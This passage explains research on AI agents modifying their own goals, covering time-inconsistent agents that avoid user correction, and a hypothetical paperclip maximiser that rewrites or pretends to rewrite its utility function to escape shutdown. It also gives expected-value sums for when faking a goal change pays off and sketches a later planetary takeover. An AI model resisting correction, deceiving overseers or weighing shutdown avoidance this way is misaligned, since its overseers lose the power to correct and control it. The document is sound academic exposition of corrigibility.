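The paper credits this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for his Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. An agent whose reward function changes halfway may behave inconsistently over time. For example, it may push rocks into a goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. The formula doesn't specify whether the agent anticipates this time inconsistency (TI) when it predicts its later actions, so the paper considers both options. A "TI-considering" agent takes into account that it may choose later actions using a different reward function, while a "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would always use its current one.

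The paper's example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. Two settings determine whether each rock or diamond in the area adds or subtracts a point. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. The user corrects both settings if the agent passes through the user's square. The agent can also flip a setting itself by stepping on a special tile.

An ordinary reward maximiser sets both values to +1 and collects everything. The TI-considering agent stays away from the user and the tiles and gathers rocks, because a correction would make its future self remove them. The TI-ignoring agent ignores how a correction would change its later choices, so it doesn't avoid the user. It is corrected and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

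These two agents correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues treated ignorance as a fault, but here designers might choose it so that they can correct the agent. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same idea to make agents safe to interrupt. An ordinary learning algorithm may also determine which kind of agent results. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will always take the best action afterwards, so it may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may be naturally TI-considering.

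The TI-ignoring agent isn't trying to help its designers, and it would be just as unconcerned if a short circuit or a thief changed its reward function. The designers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about such changes or about their own mistakes. If they had accidentally included staples in the definition of a paperclip, the TI-considering agent would try to stop them from fixing the error. The TI-ignoring agent would let them fix it, but it would also let anyone else delete the goal.

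The paper also describes agents that welcome corrections without giving up a fixed goal. One kind is a value learner that treats its designers' corrections as evidence about the reward function they intended. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. Another kind maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Both kinds have a reason to seek more information about their goal, and could go as far as forcefully interrogating the user to get it.

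### Changing the goal to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that gives up part of its goal to get more paperclips. When it reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers start to fear it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

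Suppose a paperclip maximiser would make 1,000,000 paperclips with its old goal and 400,000 with a new one. If the programmers can read its goal and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off unless it changes, keeping the old goal would produce an average of only 100,000 paperclips. A realistic agent would therefore change its goal. Pretending to change would be even better if its chance of not being caught were above 40%. The machine in the story considers pretending but decides that the programmers are too likely to catch it.

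An agent can't always keep its old goal and get the same result by copying the behaviour of an agent with a new one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that reads your utility function. The villain responds to the goal itself, so no behaviour helps unless it includes changing the goal.

The 2016 theorem rules this out by assuming modification independence, which means that the agent's next input can depend on its ordinary actions and past inputs, but not on which utility function it installed. The assumption fails in the story because the programmers read the machine's code to decide whether to switch it off. The realistic agent still scores the future by paperclips, but adopting a new goal now scores higher. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption by treating the reward function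 as "private", and notes that without it an agent may change the function to convince others that it will cooperate.

Omohundro had already described three exceptions to his argument, all of which he considered odd. One was of this kind: an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the function to its enemies to deter attacks. The other two also violate the theorem's assumptions. In one, the agent's goal is about its own utility function, so the goal depends on modifications. In the other, the utility function takes up so much storage that the agent may want to delete parts it doesn't expect to need, which frees resources that affect the rest of the world. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that would rather keep only some of its goals than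 be destroyed.

Miller and colleagues think such situations are common. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it publicly changes its utility function to hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

A series of changes can also end badly even if each one is sensible. Suppose a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and each gives half weight to both products. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they share its values. By their current goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have protected itself in the first change by adding a strong aversion to any later change that was bad for the original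 goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would have less reason to trust its new partner if the next change could easily erase the partner's fondness for thumbtacks.

An agent's incentive to change its goal depends on how much others can threaten it and how well they can read that goal. An agent far more powerful than everyone else gains nothing from their trust, so a paperclip maximiser that has already taken over the planet should keep whatever goal it has. The incentive is strongest earlier, while people can still switch the machine off. It is weaker if they can't read the machine's goal, because pretending to have a different one is then safer. If they can read it, the machine may change its goal to earn their trust, and may no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser by the time it takes over the planet.

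### What the agent must already be able to do

In the example, the realistic agent kept its goal because it could work out that its changed self would make 100 fewer paperclips. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agent knows which of its actions modify it and what each modification does. They think an important next step is to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn the consequences of self-modification. Without a good model of itself, an agent that follows the realistic formula could still overwrite its goal by accident, because the formula includes only the effects that the model predicts.

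The agent must also be able to evaluate its present goal in every future it considers. This is easy in the 2016 model, because its utility functions score histories of actions and inputs, and the format of a history never changes. A goal defined over the world has no fixed format. When the agent adopts a new model of physics, under the realistic rule it favours whichever new definition of a paperclip leads to the most paperclips by the old definition. This works only if the old definition still applies in the new model.

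If a successor is much better at planning than the agent that builds it, the agent can't work out all of the successor's choices in advance. A Gödel machine deals with this by rewriting itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase expected utility. For a paperclip maximiser, that proof would need a formal definition of a paperclip and a formal description of a world that contains both the old and new machines.
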